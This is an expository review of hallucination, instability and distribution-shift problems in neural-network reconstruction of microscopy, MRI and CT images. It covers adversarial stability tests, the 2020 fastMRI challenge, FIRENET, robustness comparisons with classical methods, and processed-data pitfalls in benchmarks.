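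The group found few hallucinations. In one of the two largest errors in the test data, the restored image lacked a structure that was too dim to show in the input. In the other, the network turned background noise into a structure.

To find such places without a true image, the group trained about five networks on the same examples in different random orders. For each pixel, a network returns a curve of likely values. The curve's centre is the restored brightness, and its width shows the uncertainty. A disagreement score between 0 and 1 measures how little the networks' curves overlap. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but small differences in training can lead to different results where the data allow several answers. The score was often much higher when the group gave the networks images of a different animal from the one in their training set.

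Disagreement among the networks is a reason to distrust a result, but they can also agree and be wrong because, as Weigert and colleagues concede, they could all make the same mistake. In the one-pixel example, with a reading of 10 and a noise variance of 9, five well-trained networks would all return about 5.5, so their disagreement would be close to zero even if the true value were 10. The width of the curves would still be large. A user needs both numbers because the width reflects noise in the measurement, while the disagreement reflects gaps in the training.

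In their 2019 review, *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction*, Belthangady and Royer call hallucination the most serious problem in using such networks for discovery. (Royer had also worked on the flatworm study.) To test whether a network can show something its training set lacks, they trained one to restore badly degraded pictures of three-letter fragments of common English words, then gave it "Witenagemot", the name of an Anglo-Saxon council, which they had kept out of the training set. The network restored it correctly. When they removed "a" and "e" from the training set, it failed on those letters. After training on 6,000 Chinese characters instead, it produced shapes partway between Chinese strokes and the blurred Latin letters. Trained on an equal mix of the two scripts, it restored the word, although the "m" gained some Chinese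 ornament.

So a network can restore familiar parts in a new arrangement, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar parts. Nobody has a complete list of the shapes inside a cell, so a researcher looking for something new can't check whether the training set covers it. Belthangady and Royer recommend confirming any discovery with separate experiments.

The warnings continued in 2021 with two comments in *Nature Methods*, Hoffman, Slavitt and Fitzpatrick's *The promise and peril of deep learning in microscopy* and *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis*. The second discusses how researchers can validate results from deep learning. Restoration has since become a standard feature of commercial equipment. Janelia's *Image Restoration*, a practical guide for microscope users, names products from Leica, Nikon, Olympus and others that produce clearer images directly from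 the microscope. This is convenient, but users who see only the clean image miss the graininess that would have shown how little light there was.

### A loop made of noise

*Learned, Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Acquisition for Photon-Efficient Scanning Microscopy* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of false structures and traces their source. It used a public set of microscope images with 50 noisy readings of each sample, and treated their average as the true image. From a single reading of one cell sample, the network produced a prominent loop absent from the true image. In a sample of mouse tissue, it drew a curved line joining two separate spots. The loop disappeared when the network received several readings of the same place, and the line was gone with five or ten.

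The group also trained a second network of a different design, which produced similar false structures in the same places. When the group gave both networks separate readings of an unchanged sample, the restored features changed from one reading to the next. The false structures therefore came largely from random noise in each reading that happened to resemble the structures the networks had learned to expect. No information was missing in the null-space sense, because the microscope had measured every pixel directly.

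Comparing networks with each other can miss this error, since two networks given the same misleading reading can produce the same false loop. Comparing results from two separate readings would reveal more, because the second reading has different noise.

### Measuring again where the output is uncertain

Scanning the whole sample many times would bring back the light damage that the network was supposed to prevent, so Ye and colleagues propose rescanning only the uncertain places. This suits scanning microscopes, which light up one small spot at a time. The microscope first makes one quick, noisy scan. For each pixel, the network returns a restored value with a lower and an upper bound, and a calibration step (conformal risk control, explained in a later section) widens the bounds until they contain the true value for about 90% of the pixels. The microscope then rescans the pixels whose bounds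 are farthest apart, and the network processes the old and new readings together. This can continue for up to 19 rounds.

In the group's examples, the false structures had wide intervals and disappeared after the rescans. The reduction in light depends on how much of the image is empty. A sparse sample needed rescans of 6% of its pixels, which the group reports took 16.7 times less light than rescanning everything. A dense sample needed rescans of 80%, which took 1.25 times less light. For three colour channels of another sample, the reductions were 2.6, 2.7 and 5.6 times.

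The largest figure is somewhat generous because it is 1 divided by 0.06, which leaves out the first scan of the whole sample. One full scan and 19 rescans of 6% of the sample use as much light as 2.14 full scans, compared with 20 for scanning everything each time, so the light dose falls by a factor of about 9. The reduction would be larger if the uncertain area shrank from round to round, as the group found it tends to do.

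The group simulated the rescans in software, using readings it already had, and the calibration guarantee formally covers only the first round. The 90% is an average over pixels, so in a 512 by 512 image some 26,000 pixels can fall outside their bounds, more than enough for a false loop. The intervals also tend to be wider where the image is brighter. If the network wrongly removes a faint structure, the spot looks like dark background and may get a narrow interval, in which case the microscope would not rescan it. The method is therefore probably better at catching added structures than missing ones.

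With ten or more readings, plain averaging became about as accurate as the network. The network's advantage is therefore greatest with few readings, which is also when it produced the false loops. Rescanning also requires a sample that stays still, and a live flatworm may move between scans. The group tested only still samples.

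## Stability tests of networks for MRI and CT, 2019–2020

The false loops in the previous section appeared and disappeared as the noise changed, although the microscope sample stayed the same. The network lacked stability, the property that a small change in the measurement causes only a small change in the output. Numerical analysts expect stability from any algorithm people rely on, and they had proved it under suitable conditions for MRI methods based on sparsity. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, were among the first to check whether neural networks for medical scans are stable.

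They chose six networks with strong published results and very different designs. Four were for MRI and two were for CT, which rebuilds a slice of the body from X-ray views taken at many angles. They tested how the networks respond to an almost invisible change in the scanned image, to a small but clearly visible extra detail, and to more scanner data than was collected in training. A dash in the table means the group did not report a result.

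| Network | Data and training images | Tiny change | Added detail | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of the data, brains | Severe errors | Kept | Cannot accept it |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33%, hearts | Severe errors | Kept | Better |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15%, knees | Severe errors | Partly lost | No better |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 views, patients | Moderate errors | – | Worse |
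| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views, random ellipses | – | Erased | Much worse |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20%, brains | – | Badly blurred | Worse |

### Searching for the worst small change

The search starts from an image x, its measurement y = Ax and the network f, which turns y into a picture. It looks for a change r to the image that maximises

Q(r) = ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term measures how far the network's picture moves when the scanned image changes by r. The second is a penalty on the size of r, and λ sets its weight. In one run the group replaced f(y) with the true image, so that the search maximised the error instead of the movement. The steps are:

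1. Fill r with tiny random values.
2. Calculate how Q would respond to a slight change in each pixel of r. Backpropagation, the calculation that normally adjusts a network's parameters in training, gives the answer.
3. Move r a short way in the direction that raises Q fastest, and add 90% of the previous move.
4. Repeat a set number of times. Stopping early gives a smaller r.

This procedure quickly finds the pattern that the network amplifies most. Suppose a network multiplies one faint pattern by 10 and passes all others on unchanged. With the step size of 0.01 that the group used for Deep MRI, and ignoring the contribution from the previous move, each round doubles the amplified pattern in r and enlarges the others by 1%. After ten rounds, the amplified pattern has grown about a thousandfold and the others by about a tenth.

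For Deep MRI, the group saved the change after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 rounds. The largest change damaged the image so badly that any doctor would have rejected it. The smallest was invisible but more dangerous, because it produced false features that a doctor could not easily rule out. With AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol that the group had drawn into a brain image faded and then disappeared as the change grew. The rest of the image looked noisy, which is common in MRI, so a reader might not realise that a detail was missing. With MRI-VN and Med 50, barely visible changes also led to misleading artifacts.

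As a control, the group ran sparsity-based methods on the same disturbed data, and the changes had no effect on them. The data therefore still contained enough information for a good picture, and the networks were at fault. This doesn't show that the older methods are stable in general, because the group had searched only for the networks' weak spots. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* reports that later comparisons also searched for weak spots in sparsity-based methods and found them sensitive too.

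### Real details that disappear

For the added-detail test, the group drew card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into the images. These details are large enough for anyone to see, as a doctor can see a small tumour, so a good method should reproduce them. Ell 50 removed all of them and DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP reproduced them, although neither had such symbols in its training images. A network can therefore show things it has not learned, as the microscopy network did with "Witenagemot".

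In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) tested a CT network of the same design as Ell 50, also trained only on ellipses. They added a bird and the logo of SIAM, a mathematical society, to an image of ellipses. The network washed out both additions, which were unlike anything in its training. It also distorted the ellipse directly above them, although it had been trained on ellipses. An unfamiliar detail can therefore spoil familiar parts of the image around it.

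Instability and the loss of the bird are different faults, and they can be distinguished by the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the scanned image that caused it. For a feature that the scanner records well, this ratio should be close to 1. If it is far above 1, the network is unstable, as with Deep MRI's response to an invisible change. If it is close to 0, the network replaces a real feature with what it learned in training. In the one-pixel example of the first section, the ratio was the weight w, which was 0.1 for the noisy reading and could never exceed 1, so that estimate could overwrite an unusual value but could not be unstable.

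Fixing one fault can cause the other. In the group's tests, networks that were very stable against tiny changes tended to do badly on added details, and those that did well on added details tended to be less stable. A program that always returns a blank image is perfectly stable but misses every detail. A second scan with fresh noise can reveal instability, as it did with the false loops, but it would not reveal a tumour that the network overwrites, because both images would look healthy.

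### More data, worse pictures

Classical methods produce better images from longer scans, as doctors expect, but Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN got worse when they received more data per image than in training, and MRI-VN stopped improving. Ell 50, trained on 50 views, deteriorated most. Its test used 25 images and sampling rates from about 33 to 500 views.

The group left the cause open, but the networks' designs suggest one. In Ell 50, a standard formula first turns the X-ray data into a rough picture, which has streaks because there are so few views. The network then estimates the error in this picture and subtracts it. It learned to do this only from pictures with 50 views. Suppose the streaks in those pictures have a strength of 10, and the network learns to subtract 10. With 200 views, the streaks might have a strength of 3. A network that still subtracts 10 would then leave an error of 7,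 which is larger than the original 3. The better data are therefore a distribution shift, a difference between the data in training and the data in use.

Deep MRI was the only network that kept improving as more lines were sampled. It is an unrolled network whose data steps put the measured frequencies back into the image, so every extra line goes straight into the output. Its training data also varied in which lines the scanner collected, though always a third of them. AUTOMAP could not be tested this way because its first layer has a fixed number of inputs.

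This matters in practice because, as Antun and colleagues point out, Philips scanners let the operator change the share of data sampled in each scan. They conclude that a hospital might need hundreds of networks, one for each combination of sampling pattern, sampling rate and image size, and would have to test each separately.

### Random noise instead of a search

Scanner noise is mostly random and isn't chosen to exploit a network's weak spots, so it spreads over all possible patterns. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, only about 1/256 of the noise's strength typically falls on any one pattern, so noise would have to be about 256 times as strong as a deliberate change to do the same damage through that pattern. On this view, the tests describe changes that will never occur in a patient's scan.

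In their 2020 journal article, Antun and colleagues gave two reasons why harmful changes could occur in practice. First, they added weaker random noise to the smallest harmful change for Deep MRI and got the same artifact. The harmful change therefore lies in a region of harmful changes, and random noise has some chance of landing there. This argument is not very strong, since that chance may be one in a billion. Second, they point out that real disturbances are not purely random, because patients move, bodies differ and equipment fails. They admit that the probability of a harmful disturbance would be very hard to estimate.

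The better evidence comes from *The troublesome kernel*, where the group added random noise to an image and gave the result to Deep MRI. They made 100 draws and kept the one that caused the largest artifact, judged by eye. They repeated this with 20 new draws, and then with a single one. The network introduced a false dark area. The group did not use the network to calculate the noise, so the objection to calculated perturbations doesn't apply.

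The experiment used one network and one kind of image, and it doesn't provide a reliable rate of false dark areas. But even if only one noise draw in a hundred caused a false dark area, a scan of 30 slices would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

False details can also appear without noise. In another experiment, a network trained on ellipses received about 12% of the full amount of data, with no noise, and drew a black area inside a white ellipse. The black area went away when the researchers added random noise, so its appearance was again a matter of chance.

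### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Real scans provide another answer to the objection. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition organised by Facebook AI Research and the NYU School of Medicine. The organisers deleted most of the lines of data from complete brain scans and asked teams to rebuild the images. They kept back the complete data for 894 of the 7,299 scans to judge the results.

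The 2020 contest was the second of its kind. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which used knee scans and drew 33 entries. At 8x acceleration, all the entries began to miss signs of disease, so the 2020 contest asked radiologists to judge how well the images showed disease instead of how good they looked. It had separate tracks for 4x and 8x acceleration, and a "Transfer" track at 4x with scans from GE and Philips machines, although the teams could train only on Siemens data.

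Eight groups submitted nineteen entries. The three in each track with the highest SSIM scores, calculated against the complete scans, went on to a review by six radiologists. The radiologists ranked them on six cases per track without knowing which team had made which image.

| Track | Team | SSIM | Mean rank by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4x | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
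| 4x | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 8x | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8x | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| 8x | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

SSIM at first appeared to agree well with the radiologists' rankings. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave the best rank to the entry with the highest SSIM. They ranked Neurospin and ATB in the opposite order from SSIM, but the two were almost equal on both measures.

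Radiologists found hallucinations in all three tracks, even though the networks were finalists and the images had high SSIM scores. At 4x acceleration, Neurospin's network added a nonexistent blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. At 8x, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edges of a tumour. ResoNNance's network produced a false groove in the brain's surface, or perhaps a false vessel.

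Sometimes a network turned an abnormality into normal anatomy, such as a groove or a vessel. This is worse than adding a groove to healthy tissue, because it replaces a sign of disease with a reassuring structure. In at least one case, an early stage of a network appears to have created an artifact that later stages reshaped into what looked like normal anatomy. A radiologist might have recognised and discounted the original artifact.

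The score could miss all this because a small false detail barely changes an average, as in the low-light benchmarks. If a false vessel affected a thousandth of the image and lowered the local score there from 0.96 to zero, the average would fall by about 0.001, which is the gap between Neurospin and ATB at 4x. Scores varied far more than that between scans, with 95% of AIRS Medical's scores at 4x lying between 0.914 and 0.987.

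SSIM fell much more for differences that don't matter to doctors. One team, HungryGrads, made the air around the head almost perfectly black, whereas the reference images have noise there. This lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, some 300 times as much as the false vessel in the estimate above. In the 2019 contest, one team had used a separate network to add the noise back.

The Transfer track also showed that networks can be sensitive to how a scanner saves its raw data. GE scanners omit some extra samples that Siemens and Philips scanners keep. This difference has little to do with the patient, but it can lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 unless someone adjusts for it. Several radiologists said that none of the images in the 8x and Transfer tracks would be acceptable.

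The contest doesn't show how often such errors occur, because the organisers chose the cases and didn't count the hallucinations, which they knew of no way to detect automatically. They also simulated acceleration by deleting lines from complete scans, whereas the signal in a truly accelerated scan can fade differently during recording. A single image of a false vessel also can't show whether the network is unstable or would produce the same vessel every time. But the errors appeared in data that nobody had deliberately disturbed, even though the leading networks all had steps that pulled the output towards the measurements. The organisers thought some of the artificial disturbances in the stability tests were unrealistic, but still concluded that hallucination was a real concern, particularly at higher accelerations.

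### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

By a classical theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so if a problem has a stable solution, some network solves it stably. The theorem does not explain why training so often finds an unstable network instead. In *AI techniques in medical imaging may lead to incorrect diagnoses*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the stability tests, Hansen argued that trial and error would never reveal the limits of these methods and that only mathematics could. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for certain problems a suitable network exists but no algorithm can compute it from training data.

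The two-pixel camera shows how this can happen. Suppose it records a times the first pixel plus b times the second, where the sensitivities a and b are both very close to 1, and the reading is 10. A method based on sparsity looks for the answer with the smallest total brightness. If a is slightly larger than b, this is (10, 0), or very nearly, and if b is slightly larger, it is (0, 10), or very nearly. A computer receives a and b digit by digit. If all the digits so far agree, the next one might reverse the answer, but the computer has to answer at some point. Training examples don't help if they have the same rounding. The safest answer is (5, 5), which is wrong by about 7 in either case. The computer can therefore always get within about 7 of the right answer, but a much closer answer is never guaranteed.

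The theorem makes a similar claim about accuracy in general. For any whole number K above 2, there are classes of problems with the following properties:

- No algorithm can reliably produce a network that is correct to K digits, and one that makes random choices succeeds at most half the time.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but may need arbitrarily many training data.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with an amount of data fixed in advance.

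All of these problems are well-conditioned, meaning they are not unusually sensitive by the usual standards of numerical analysis. To check the first claim, the group trained networks on 8,000 examples of small problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For a class where networks should not be able to reach one digit of accuracy (an error below 0.1), two types of network had errors of 0.26 and 0.30. Raising the precision of the inputs from about one part in a thousand to one in a billion barely changed these errors.

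This theorem shows that a good network can exist without training being able to find it, but it does not establish why the false vessels appeared. The group constructed the problem classes for the proof and defined "correct" as close to the output of a sparsity-based method, rather than to the patient's brain. In some classes the barrier appears only at the sixth digit, a difference no radiologist would notice. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) also stresses that the answer depends on the conditions.

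Training against disturbances doesn't easily solve the problem either. Suppose two training images, (9, 1) and (1, 9), give the same measurement of 10. Colbrook and colleagues show that a network trained to withstand the worst small disturbance will return their average, (5, 5), which is stable but wrong for both. Their experiments with larger images fit this. A network trained on noise-free data from ellipses reproduced the small text "Can u see it?" but was unstable. The same design trained on noisy data was stable but almost erased the text. This is again a trade-off between unstable output and lost detail. It arises in both cases because very different images can have nearly the same data, which later papers turned into general theorems.

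The group's own proposal is FIRENET, short for "fast iterative restarted network". An algorithm builds it from the forward model and a description of how sparse the images are, by turning the steps of a classical sparsity-based method into layers. For a network whose number of layers is proportional to n, the error is at most a constant times

δ + e^(−n)

where δ covers the noise in the data and how far the true image is from being exactly sparse. The second term shrinks quickly with more layers, and for n = 5 it is already below 0.01. The first term can't shrink, but it grows only in proportion to the noise, so a small disturbance cannot cause a large jump. This holds for every disturbance, including those that no search has found.

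The guarantee requires that the image be close to sparse in wavelets at every scale, and that any two different sparse images give clearly different data. The two-pixel camera fails the second condition, since (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both sparse and have the same sum. For MRI, the group proved that this condition holds with high probability if the scanner picks enough frequencies at random according to a particular scheme.

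They then ran the search for harmful changes against FIRENET, tuning the search much more and using disturbances at least as large as those that had ruined AUTOMAP's pictures. The resulting error was at most of the same order as the disturbance. When they attached 25 layers of FIRENET to the end of AUTOMAP, the combined network produced a good picture from data that had ruined AUTOMAP's.

FIRENET uses a hand-made prior, with no knowledge of anatomy from training images, so it may need more data than a trained network to show the same detail. The guarantee also doesn't automatically apply to a hospital's scanner. The fastMRI contest, for example, used nearly regular lines instead of random ones to match common practice. Even where all the conditions hold, δ limits the total error and not the error at any one spot, so a lesion too faint to add more than δ to the total can vanish without breaking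 the guarantee.

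## The reply that classical methods fail in the same way, 2020–2022

In the stability tests, Antun and colleagues searched for the disturbance that hurt a network most, then gave the same disturbed data to a sparsity-based method, which still performed well. One flaw in this control is that a disturbance tailored to one method won't necessarily hurt another. A fair comparison needs a separate search for the disturbance that hurts each method most. Two groups did this in 2020 and 2021, and both concluded that good networks are about as robust as classical methods.

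### Worst-case noise for a method without layers

The search relies on backpropagation through the layers of a network. A classical method has no layers, because it solves a new minimisation problem for every scan. But a computer solves that problem by repeating the same few steps, so Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, wrote out these steps as the layers of a network and ran the search on that network.

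Their classical method was total-variation minimisation (TV), which looks for an image that fits the data and has the smallest differences between neighbouring pixels. They chose it as a reference because mathematicians have proved it robust under suitable conditions. They compared it with standard networks on random weighted sums of a signal's values, MRI frequencies, CT views and real knee scans from the fastMRI collection. In each setting they raised the noise step by step and plotted the error for random noise and for the worst noise of the same strength that the search could find.

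Without noise, TV can recover a suitable signal exactly, so it has the advantage at the low-noise end of the curves. At medium and high noise the networks did better. In every setting, at least one network withstood worst-case noise as well as TV did, without any elaborate defence in training. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) provides some theory for this pattern. It shows that networks can be very robust when the noise is large, though they often miss high accuracy when it is very small.

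The result is weaker for the case closest to hospital practice, because the networks became less robust when Genzel and colleagues switched to the fastMRI contest's sampling pattern, which drops whole parallel lines.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, widened the comparison to four methods for knee scans at 4x acceleration:

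- U-Net, a simple trained network that cleans up a rough image.
- VarNet, an unrolled network with data steps, then among the best on fastMRI.
- ConvDecoder, a network with no training. It starts from random parameters and adjusts them until its output fits the one measurement, so its prior comes from its structure and settings.
- ℓ1 minimisation, the classical method that assumes few wavelets.

For the two methods without training, the group found disturbances differently. They took the method's usual objective, added a reward for moving away from the true image, and adjusted the image and the disturbance together. Then they discarded that image and ran the method normally on the data with the disturbance added. The disturbances were up to 8% as strong as the measured data. The group tested each one on all four methods, using ten knee images.

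Each of the four methods was vulnerable to disturbances tailored to it. Disturbances tailored to U-Net hurt ℓ1 minimisation only mildly, and vice versa. So the measurements of Antun and colleagues were right, but they don't support the conclusion that the classical method is safer.

The experiment doesn't establish the reverse either. ConvDecoder did slightly better than U-Net and ℓ1 minimisation, and VarNet slightly worse, but Darestani and colleagues decline to rank them. Their search can stop at a bad disturbance before finding the worst one, and this may happen for one method but not another.

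A method with a stability proof can still fail, because such proofs usually guarantee only that the output moves at most K times as far as the data, and K can be large. The proofs also have conditions. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022) explain in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms* that Tikhonov regularisation always has such a bound. The bound for ℓ1 minimisation relies on a rather strict condition, roughly the one that FIRENET needs and the two-pixel camera does not meet.

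Neither group designed its disturbances to resemble anything a patient would cause. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, which searched for the small rotations and scanner noise most damaging to the regions that matter for diagnosis. Both U-Net and VarNet were sensitive enough that diagnostic information could disappear. They were about equally sensitive, which is surprising because Genzel and colleagues had found that steps enforcing agreement with the data, which VarNet includes, can improve robustness.

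### Adding noise in training

Genzel and colleagues also offered an explanation for some of the earlier failures. Many experiments train networks on simulated measurements without noise. The group called this an "inverse crime", the specialist term for tests in which the simulation suits the method too well. Networks trained this way became unstable at higher noise levels, and adding random noise to the training measurements was an effective remedy.

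A single faint feature shows why. Suppose the scanner records it at a hundredth of its strength, so s = 0.01, and its true size varies with a variance of 1. A network trained on noise-free data learns to multiply the reading by 100, because that restores the feature exactly. In use, it multiplies the noise by 100 as well. If the training data contain noise, the factor with the smallest average squared error is

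s / (s² + noise variance)

With a noise variance of 0.0025, the factor is 0.01 / 0.0026, or about 3.8. No feature can have a factor above 10 at this variance, however faintly the scanner records it.

The same formula appears in the stability bound that del Aguila Pla and colleagues give for Tikhonov regularisation, with twice the penalty weight λ in place of the noise variance. For a simple network that only multiplies, adding noise in training therefore has the same effect as choosing a classical penalty. If such a network is trained without noise and compared with a well-tuned classical method, the comparison is between a penalty of zero and a sensible one, so the instability that appears is partly a result of how the experiment was set up.

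The remedy also loses real detail. Multiplying the faint reading by 3.8 instead of 100 recovers only 4% of the feature, and the prior replaces the rest. Colbrook and colleagues' noise-trained network likewise became stable but nearly erased a line of text. A later theorem, covered in the section on proofs, shows that training with noise cannot guarantee that a network won't invent features. A lack of noise in training also doesn't explain the false vessels in the 2020 fastMRI contest, since those networks had learned from real scans, which contain noise.

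### Other scanners and other body parts

A hospital may use a network trained on another hospital's knee scans. According to Darestani and colleagues, until 2021 nobody had systematically measured how much worse accelerated MRI performs under such a distribution shift. They tested three kinds of shift.

For the first, they trained or tuned all methods on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee scans from Stanford, whose slices were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm and therefore noisier. For the second, they trained on knees and tested on brains, and vice versa, with 100 images of each. For the third, they tested on difficult images, the 100 out of 995 knee slices that a fifth method, i-RIM, reconstructed worst. They used a fifth method so that none of the four being tested would influence the choice.

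In all three tests every method lost quality, and the drop in SSIM was about the same for all of them. A method that was ahead on familiar data therefore usually stayed ahead on unfamiliar data. Even ℓ1 minimisation suffered, although it learns nothing from images except the setting of λ. The difficult images contained more fine detail than average, which lies in the frequencies that an accelerated scan mostly skips, so here the limit was largely in the measurement. (A few had noisy reference images, for which a low score means little.)

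This is good evidence against the idea that classical methods cope better with a change in the data, but equal drops in a score can come from different faults. After the change from knees to brains, U-Net and VarNet left ghost-like traces of the skipped lines in some images. ℓ1 minimisation produced similar traces with or without that change. A radiologist who works with the classical method would see them every day and could learn to discount them, whereas the networks' traces appeared on unfamiliar scans, where nobody would expect them.

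The Stanford result also depends on a correction. Those scans had a lower frequency resolution, which worsened VarNet's results in particular, so the group raised it by hand before comparing the methods. That was reasonable for studying one shift at a time, but a hospital would first have to know that the correction was needed.

The classical method is also easier to correct. Darestani and colleagues note that a few images from the new scanner may be enough to retune λ, while a trained network probably needs larger and more varied training data.

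### Small lesions

The error curves of Genzel and colleagues and the scores for distribution shift are averages over the whole image. They barely change when a small detail is wrong, as with the false vessels in the fastMRI contest, so a network can match total variation on every curve and still lose a lesion. The tests by Antun and colleagues showed particular details vanishing but did not measure how often this happens.

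Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, looked systematically for lost details. They considered that a lesion might be missing either because the skipped lines held all the information about it, or because the information was still in the data but was faint and rare in training. Better training could fix only the second problem.

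*Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of an extended study by the group, with new experiments. The researchers added a blob of ten connected pixels to a knee image before simulating the acceleration. For each slice, they tried eleven random shapes and positions and kept the one that the network reproduced worst. They counted the blob as lost if the squared error in and around it, divided by the total squared brightness there, was above 0.25. They then retrained the networks on images with such blobs, giving extra weight to errors at the blobs, which they call robust training.

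| Network | Acceleration | Blob lost, normal training | Blob lost, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4x | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| U-Net | 8x | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| I-RIM | 4x | 10.6% | 0.01% |
| I-RIM | 8x | 91.0% | 2.9% |

In more than 99% of cases the accelerated data with the blob differed measurably from the data without it. Together with the success of retraining, this supports the second explanation, at least for blobs. Robust training hardly changed the rest of the image. U-Net's SSIM at 4x went from 0.721 to 0.719.

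Robust training helped much less with real lesions. A radiologist had marked cartilage damage, bone marrow lesions and other abnormalities in the knee scans. At 4x, robust training slightly raised the average error inside the marked boxes for U-Net, from 0.0521 to 0.0528, and lowered it for I-RIM, from 0.0465 to 0.0457. The group also trained a classifier to detect abnormal patches. It missed 10.3% of them in U-Net's ordinary 4x images and 9.8% after robust training. This is the 4.8% reduction in the paper's abstract, and it was not statistically significant. The classifier was a questionable measure in any case, since it missed more lesions in the complete scans (13.9%) than in U-Net's reconstructions.

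When the researchers trained I-RIM on the marked lesions instead of blobs, its error on lesions at 4x fell by 9%, but it lost blobs in 17% of slices, up from 11%. Getting better at one kind of small detail evidently doesn't carry over to the other.

On 22 images with real abnormalities, Darestani and colleagues found that VarNet reproduced the small features best, followed by U-Net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation, the same order as for overall quality. This is their main evidence that better networks don't get good average scores by losing small details. But when they added bright artificial squares, two to five pixels wide, in random positions, ConvDecoder did best at every size and VarNet did much worse. They suspect that the squares are too unlike real features to be a useful test.

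They may be right, although 22 images is a small sample. If so, the same doubt applies to the card symbols and lettering in the earlier stability tests, which look no more like a lesion than a white square does. A network's handling of a playing-card symbol may not predict whether it would keep or erase a tumour. Settling this would take many more scans with confirmed lesions, which are much harder to collect than scans with drawn-in shapes.

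### Scores from processed data

These comparisons all assume that the test data resemble what a scanner records. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022 as *Implicit data crimes*) showed that this assumption is often false.

Raw scanner data are scarce, but public databases hold plenty of finished MRI images. Researchers therefore download finished images, compute the frequencies a scanner would have recorded, delete some of them, and test how well a method restores the image. But many commercial scanners have already enlarged these images in a hidden step that surrounds the recorded frequencies with zeros, often doubling the grid by default. The real data then sit in the centre of the computed grid, and the outer part is artificial.

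Test patterns usually sample the centre more densely than the edges, so they collect a larger share of the real data than the nominal acceleration would give. The group calculated the effect for patterns that sample 17% of the whole grid, a nominal acceleration of 6x. With a doubled grid, a pattern mildly concentrated in the centre collected 24% of the real data, a true acceleration of 4.1x, and a strongly concentrated one collected 38%, a true acceleration of 2.6x.

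To measure the effect on scores, the group processed raw knee scans in several ways, with 2,971 images per version, and trained and tested three methods on each version. Doubling the grid lowered the error by 26% to 42%, although the methods themselves were no better. With the mildly concentrated pattern, compressed sensing and the neural network had the same error on unpadded data, 0.0131. On padded data, the error was 0.0098 for compressed sensing and 0.0081 for the network, a 17% lead due entirely to the processing. The source of the images can therefore determine whether a network beats a classical method.

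JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, causes a similar problem. In one example, training and testing a network on JPEG images at the default setting lowered its error by 30%, although the results looked the same. The reference image had lost the same detail, so the network no longer had to recover it.

The fastMRI collection contains raw data, so the experiments on it by Darestani and colleagues avoid this problem. If a network was tested on downloaded images, a hospital might wrongly trust the stated acceleration. A method scored at a nominal 6x may have been working at only 2.6x, and at a true 6x its prior would have to supply much more of the image than it did in the test.

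## Methods for flagging prior-dominated regions in images, 2020–2026

Most scores in the previous sections are averages over a whole image, so they don't show which parts came from the prior. Since 2020, researchers have developed several ways to mark suspicious regions on the image. Some need the true image, which a hospital doesn't have after an accelerated scan. Others work without it but rely on stronger assumptions.

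### Splitting the error into measured and null parts

Bhadra and colleagues, who divided images into a measured part and a null part, used the same division to map errors. Let A⁺ be the pseudoinverse of the forward model A, which turns the data into the smallest image that reproduces them. For any image x,

measured part = A⁺Ax

null part = x − A⁺Ax

In the two-pixel camera, A adds the pixels and A⁺ gives half the sum to each, so A⁺A replaces both pixels with their average. The true image (9, 1) again splits into (5, 5) and (4, −4), and the network's first proposal of (9, 3) splits into (6, 6) and (3, −3). There are then two error maps:

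- The measurement-space map is the output's measured part minus A⁺y, here (6, 6) − (5, 5) = (1, 1).
- The null-space map is the output's null part minus the true null part, here (3, −3) − (4, −4) = (−1, 1).

The measurement-space map needs only the data, but it shows error that the data step already removes by turning (9, 3) into (8, 2). The remaining error of (−1, 1) is in the null space, and calculating it requires the true image. Iagaru and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to using the maps in practice.

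The definition also fails to flag some missing structures. It sets the null-space map to zero wherever the output's null part is zero, so that a reconstruction without a prior can't count as a hallucination. The output (5, 5) therefore gets a map of zeros, although it misses the bright pixel.

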